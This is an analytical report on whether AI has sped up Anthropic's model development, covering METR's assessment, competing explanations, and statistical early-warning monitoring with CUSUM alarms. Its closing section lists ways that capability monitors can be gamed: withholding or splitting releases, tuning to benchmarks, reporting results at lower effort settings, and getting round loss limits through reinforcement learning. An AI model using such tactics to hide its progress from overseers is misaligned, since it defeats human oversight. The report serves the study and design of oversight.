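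Mythos Preview can be a jump on the AECI either way, because the index does not count cost.

### Anthropic's case that AI was not the cause

A larger model may cause a one-time step, whereas AI systems that speed up research could change the slope of the trend lastingly. Anthropic therefore examined whether AI had caused the bend, and gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

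In interviews, the people responsible for the advances said they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details would reveal sensitive research. It attributed the advances to human research, which is a different explanation from model size alone.

Also, any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier, weaker models, so the bend could not measure how much Mythos Preview itself would contribute to building later models.

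Anthropic also surveyed technical staff about how much the model raised their productivity compared with having no AI, and the typical answer was about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an increase about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold increase in productivity speeds up progress only about 1.3-fold.

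Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research doubts even the fourfold figure. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he takes it to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and writing, and calls that very unlikely. The survey was an informal, voluntary staff poll, so it is weak evidence for a precise number.

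Finally, several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major discovery proved overstated when Anthropic followed up on them. In some cases, the model had carried out a method that a person had specified.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Later models could show whether the faster rate had lasted, but many of them were not public. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did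 not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is more informative than the 95% interval. The interval excludes a ratio of 1, so sampling error alone probably does not explain the faster rate. But METR could get a ratio of 1.1 from the same data, which would mean hardly any acceleration. METR allowed for this uncertainty in its overall judgement, concluding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

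Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would weaken the case for a speed-up at Anthropic. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, in which case the comparison with other developers would understate Anthropic's progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible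 interpretations.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A finding of fast progress could have appealed to investors, but the company's chief executive was also calling for a slowdown, so its interests were mixed.

### A step, a steeper slope or both

A large step halfway through a year can look like a faster trend for the whole year. METR's figures imply an old rate of about 15.3 points a year and a new one of 29. If Mythos Preview added a step of 5.8 points in April, the possible gains from October 2025 to October 2026 are:

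| What happened | Gain in a year | Compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.3 points | 1 |
| A step in April, then the old rate | 21.1 points | 1.4 times |
| A step in April, then 1.63 times the old rate | 25.9 points | 1.7 times |
| 1.9 times the old rate all year | 29.1 points | 1.9 times |

A regression can exaggerate a pure step even more. If models are evenly spaced and the step comes in the middle of the year, a line fitted to that year alone has a slope 1.6 times the old rate. That slope is inside METR's 95% interval, so the interval alone does not rule out a step.

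The stronger evidence against a step alone comes from unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a step at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate could explain the public models, but not the internal ones. After a pure step, later models would rise along a line parallel to the old one, but the internal models kept moving further away from it. According to Mowshowitz, including them raised the estimated ratio to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

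However, dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the internal models have the same dates as released models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. They are probably different versions of the same underlying models, so counting both versions overstates the amount of independent evidence.

dprkay redrew METR's graph under several assumptions. A step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised the figure to 1.69. These are fits by a commenter who chose their form after seeing the data, and the error bars on the scores are very large. They show that a mixture of a step and a milder slope change is possible, not that it is more likely than METR's single faster trend.

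The separate line for models outside the Mythos family matters most for efficiency, because those models are cheaper. In dprkay's fit, that line rises 34.8 points a year, against 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If the cheaper models started 4.5 points behind, they would catch up within about eight months, so one of the two slopes must soon change. dprkay suggests that the cheaper models are catching up partly by learning from Mythos's outputs, a technique called distillation. Even if the original Mythos Preview had only extended the efficiency frontier, distillation would move it quickly, but only until the cheaper models caught up.

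METR also said it was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This seems to count against the idea that Mythos Preview was simply larger, but dprkay points out that the statement may concern only the overall growth rate. Training computation could have grown steadily while Anthropic used less than the trend for Opus 4.7 and the full amount for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview would then be on trend for its size, and the gap between the two models would be weak evidence of better techniques.

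### A late arrival of the 2024 speed-up

In a comment on METR's findings added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist offers an explanation that does not require AI to have sped up research. When the public ECI is broken down by company, the 2024 speed-up was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the index for a while. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible even in the public scores.

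On this account, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale training of models to reason, and Anthropic did so later. nostalgebraist notes that the industry's frontier has not doubled its pace twice, to four times its pre-2024 rate. Anthropic was improving somewhat faster than OpenAI before the two changes, so it was also faster after both, and it took the lead.

The all-developer ratio of 1.4 fits this account. If OpenAI sped up before METR's baseline period or early in it, the industry's old rate would be higher than Anthropic's, and the same recent progress would look less unusual. A changing mix of companies can also speed up an aggregate even when no company has changed pace. In Todd's example, OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share increases.

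The argument has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, about eight months before the supposed break, so the explanation works only if the large-scale training came well after the feature. Second, a similar slope ratio is weak evidence of a similar cause, because many different changes could double a rate and both ratios are uncertain.

Later models could help show which explanation is right. Anthropic's trend line should stay roughly straight at the new rate if its acceleration was a delayed version of OpenAI's, but should keep getting steeper if better AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. dprkay leans towards the second view, guessing that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice that rate. With so few models and such large error bars, it is hard to tell a straight line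 from a gradually steepening one.

### AI or research computation

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. These views are compatible because the causes of an acceleration can change over time. They are also consistent with Anthropic's claim that human research produced Mythos Preview.

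Anthropic's staff did not all agree on the cause. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts METR's estimate of the acceleration but not the share it gives to AI. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and this research computation is separate from the computation that trains the final model. METR's statement about training computation therefore does not rule it out. Tadepalli uses a simple formula by Greenblatt:

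software progress = labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If AI doubles the work that researchers can do, a sensible company will also double the computing power for their experiments, and progress will double. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and computation for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI, 36% for the extra research computation and 20% for everything else.

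The split assumes that extra computation costs the same however much a company adds. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, explains that the price probably rises because a company has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. The company would then add less computation, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. By Tadepalli's calculation, that share reaches 80% only if the cost of extra computation rises about 2.5 times with every doubling.

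Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. In the example, doubling labour alone would speed up progress 1.46-fold, and doubling computation alone 1.37-fold. If Anthropic would have bought the extra computation anyway, AI should get credit only for the speed-up from labour. If it bought the computation because AI had produced more ideas to test, it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra computation without AI, and METR's larger share is reasonable. Deciding which case applies requires knowing how much research computation Anthropic added and why.

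Another check is whether AI could have sped up researchers enough to explain a faster trend. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, considers this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability depends on both better techniques and more training computation. If computation grows at its old pace and AI doubles the overall rate of progress, techniques must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour must increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess is that doubling the rate today would take 10 times the labour.

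Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times, which matches Cotra's guess. It also roughly matches METR's estimate when that estimate is combined with Anthropic's much more cautious view from April. With a power of 0.19, a 12-fold increase speeds up progress 1.6-fold, while 80% of the acceleration from 1 to 1.9 gives a speed-up of about 1.7-fold. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of these calculations rely on employees' guesses about how productive they would be without AI. METR may have better grounds for its 80%, but according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted them.

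## Using jump detection as an early warning

METR's assessment of Anthropic looked back over more than two years of models to judge whether progress had already sped up. Anyone who wants an early warning instead has to decide after each release whether to raise an alarm or wait for the next model. If the change is real, waiting delays the alarm.

### Adding up evidence across releases

An analyst who tests each model separately, and raises an alarm only when one is two standard deviations ahead of the trend, can miss evidence that builds up over several models. For example, three models in a row that are each 1.5 standard deviations ahead would raise no alarm, although together they are 2.6 standard deviations ahead if their errors are independent.

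The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for checking quality in factories:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

The score z(t) is how many standard deviations release t is ahead of the trend. Subtracting the allowance k at every release keeps ordinary scatter from building up. The total S never falls below zero, so a run of weak models cannot hide a later speed-up. The analyst raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h.

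Take the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has been rising by 14 points a year. Suppose that a record-setting model comes out every two months, a little less often than in practice, and that scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the measurement error of the newest models. With k = 0.5 and invented scores, a doubling of the pace just after the third release might look like this:

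| Release | Months since the pace doubled | Points above old trend | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | – | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With h = 4, the alarm comes at the sixth release, six months after the change. Lowering h to 2 moves the alarm to the fifth release, four months after the change. Lowering h to 1 causes a false alarm at the second release, before the change.

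Over many such series, the approximate averages are:

| h | Wait for a false alarm | Delay if the pace doubles | Delay after a one-time step of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 releases (2 years) | 1.7 releases (3.5 months) | 2.6 releases (5 months) |
| 2 | 39 releases (6.5 years) | 2.2 releases (4.5 months) | 4.4 releases (9 months) |
| 3 | 119 releases (20 years) | 2.7 releases (5.5 months) | 6.4 releases (13 months) |
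| 4 | 338 releases (56 years) | 3.0 releases (6 months) | 8.3 releases (17 months) |

Raising the threshold h by 1 makes false alarms about three times rarer. When the analyst is watching for a doubled pace, it delays detection by only about a month or less, because each new model is further from the old trend line than the last. A high threshold therefore makes sense in this case, but it delays detection much more when the analyst wants to catch small steps.

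The false-alarm figures apply when the analyst knows the old trend exactly. If the true pace has always been 16 points a year and the analyst's line rises by 14, the gap grows with every release. With h = 4, the rule would raise an alarm at the tenth release, after 20 months, even with no noise and no change in pace. Refitting the line after each release would reduce this error, but a real speed-up would then raise the line too, making it harder to detect. A reasonable compromise is to fix the baseline period in advance and count the uncertainty in the fitted slope as part of the noise.

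An alarm also doesn't show what kind of change occurred. A one-time step of six points would set off the h = 4 alarm at the second release after the step, sooner than a doubled pace would. The right threshold depends on the response an alarm triggers. A company might use h = 2 to start an internal review and h = 4 to delay its next training run.

### A doubled pace as a trigger

Anthropic already has a similar trigger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to its models' abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026 as two conditions. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the cause is plausibly AI automating that research, rather than faster growth in computing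 power or other inputs.

Using the fastest past rate as the baseline makes the threshold harder to reach than using an average. Anthropic's version of the ECI rose by about 15.3 points a year on average before October 2025. If the company had sustained 18 points a year for part of that time, using that rate as the baseline would lower METR's ratio from 1.9 to 1.6.

A threshold on the pace of progress addresses a criticism METR made in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. It also found a staff survey in the report to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample, and recommended indicators that would give earlier warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February.

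According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

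METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

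No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's interval for the acceleration on Anthropic's index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models in the fit. If the July figure was about as uncertain, an estimate of 1.97 would mean a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. A company that waits for its best estimate to pass 2 will give no warning about half the time when the true factor is exactly 2. A company that acts on a 20% chance that the factor has passed 2 would give an earlier warning, at an estimate of about 1.75.

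The factor also depends on the baseline used. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August comparison as between the current pace of research and its pace without AI. The policy's first condition, in Cotra's summary, compares the current pace with a past one. If ideas have become harder to find, for example, research could be twice as fast as it would be without AI but only 1.5 times as fast as it used to be.

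Slow disclosure added to the detection delay. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. Anthropic's index, at its recent rate of 29 points a year, would rise 9 points in that time, a gain that would have taken seven months at the old rate. The same week, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.

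That conclusion is reasonable but not secure, because the measured factor is slightly below 2 and the baseline is disputable. The second condition is easier to meet because it requires only that AI be a plausible cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is enough.

### When one indicator breaks and the others don't

A warning system with several indicators needs a rule for when they conflict. A clear case arose in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed average loss as a common measure for comparing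 developers and informing shared safety standards.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, loss falls more in the six months after the break than in the three years before it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of about 4 to 10 times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

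Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), shows a break at that time. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason before answering. The balance between these two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they combine the two kinds of progress, whereas loss measures only text prediction.

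In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives a reason to take this seriously: loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to Techkoll, Kaplan also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities, as measured by the ECI and other metrics, while hardly changing loss. The reasoning models of 2024 could therefore change the ECI trend without changing the loss trend, and better pretraining in 2026 could change the loss trend but not the ECI trend.

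For the ECI to show no change at all, though, progress in using tokens would have to slow down just as pretraining sped up. A simpler possibility is that too little time has passed for the indices to show the change. Suppose that only 1 of the ECI's 14 points a year used to come from lower loss. A sevenfold speed-up would raise that to 7 points and the total to 20, if everything else stayed the same. With the noise assumed above and h = 4, CUSUM would typically raise an alarm after five releases, or ten months, which is how long after the break METR wrote its note.

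In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) questions whether the break in loss reflects faster research. In gw's alternative explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the old trend was unusually flat and the new one is a temporary catch-up. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true.

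Anthropic's loss curve gives this some support. According to Techkoll, it also seems to have steepened in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies used different test data, so the curves are not directly comparable. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas a lasting speed-up in research would keep it falling at the new rate.

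How an analyst combines indicators affects the error rates as much as the choice of h. Suppose that two independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year and an 80% chance of catching a real speed-up. Acting when either one signals a speed-up catches 96% of real ones, with a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. Requiring both to signal cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.25% but catches only 64% of real speed-ups. The ECI and the MCI are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than these figures imply. Disagreement between an index and loss can result from the kind of progress being made rather than an error in either measure.

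Loss could also serve directly as a limit. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal that each developer adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a milestone. Setting such a limit doesn't require estimating a trend, so it avoids most of the statistical problems above. But the trend still determines how much notice developers get before they reach the limit. A limit 0.05 below the current loss would be more than two years away at OpenAI's old rate, but less than four months away at the new rate.

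### What a jump in efficiency foretells

These triggers all track capability or loss, not the cost of running a model. A jump in efficiency could matter in a different way, and people can reasonably disagree about what it predicts.

A jump in efficiency at least makes existing abilities cheaper. If the price of a 70% score falls fivefold, everyone can afford five times as much work at that level, though the best-funded buyers gain no new abilities. This matters for misuse as well as ordinary use, even if the record score does not change.

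An efficiency jump is a better predictor of new abilities on tasks where larger budgets still raise scores. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete AISI's simulated network attack, so a model three times as efficient could finish it with 10 million. On HealthBench, much larger budgets barely raised scores, so a large efficiency gain would reveal almost no new abilities.

The most serious possibility is that efficiency speeds up AI research itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two ways in which this could happen. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research output it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Research needs all its tasks done, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. In the model, total research output is

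R = [ α^(1/σ) × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do, L the number of human researchers, X the AI labour available, in units of one researcher, and σ a measure of how easily one task can stand in for another. (The formula applies until AI can do so many tasks that its labour is spread too thin.) Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. The formula then gives these levels of output, compared with human researchers working alone:

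| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human labour | 4.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 100 times human labour | 5.5 times | 32.5 times |

A forecast based on an efficiency jump should depend on how much of the research AI can already do. If AI can do half the tasks, a tenfold jump in efficiency raises research output by only 27%, and even unlimited AI labour would not take output past 5.9 times the human level. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, the same jump more than triples output.

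Tadepalli then asks under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without additional computing power or human researchers. Capability and efficiency each have a rate of return, the number of times they double when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns have to exceed 1, because neither kind of progress can replace the other. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that allowed for this uncertainty, progress became self-sustaining in 49% of cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%.

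The best argument for monitoring efficiency separately is that knowing its rate of progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration sustains itself, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. The acceleration sustained itself in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. But existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

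Only a lasting change in the rate would shift the forecast this much. A level shift gives researchers a one-time increase in AI labour but does not change the return on their next round of work. A cut in a provider's profit margin gives the provider's own researchers no extra AI labour, since their computing power costs the same as before.

Cotra expects more from the acceleration already under way, and warns that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, Bot Mutiny reports. In Tadepalli's terms, humans still do some essential tasks, and cheaper AI labour will have a limited effect until that changes.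 Tadepalli's model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments and train AI, which could slow research even if AI could do every task.

### What a monitor can miss

Public releases lag behind the models a company already has. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, and some models are never released. According to Brinsa, METR accounted for this by dating each unreleased model from the day it became available to most employees. But METR did not test these models itself, so this series still depends on the company's own measurements.

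A company's release dates can also unintentionally distort the apparent trend. If the company holds back a record-setting model for four months, the ECI trend rises by 4.7 points in the meantime. Four months of progress at double the usual pace would produce a lead of the same size, so the delay would hide the speed-up. Splitting one advance into several releases exaggerates it instead. A model 1.5 standard deviations ahead of the trend adds 1 to the CUSUM total, so five nearly identical versions add 5, enough to set off an alarm at h = 4. Counting all versions of a model as one release avoids this.

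A company can raise a model's score by tuning it to the monitored benchmarks, with little gain in general ability. Once a threshold has consequences, the company also has a reason to keep its measured progress low, for example by reporting results at lower effort settings or leaving out the benchmarks on which it has improved most. It could get around a limit on loss by putting more into reinforcement learning, which can increase capability with almost no change in loss. Private tasks that the company has never seen are a partial defence, as long as they are not already too easy.

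Indicators from inside an AI company may give earlier notice, but they measure the pace of progress less directly. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. One of METR's *Notes* argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers can do. Experiments still take time, so individual researchers could reach that point well before models improve twice as fast.

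Finally, scores can change after an alarm. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, making the trend less steep. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% drop is about a month of progress. An analyst monitoring such a series has to rerun the whole calculation after each revision and recheck past alarms.
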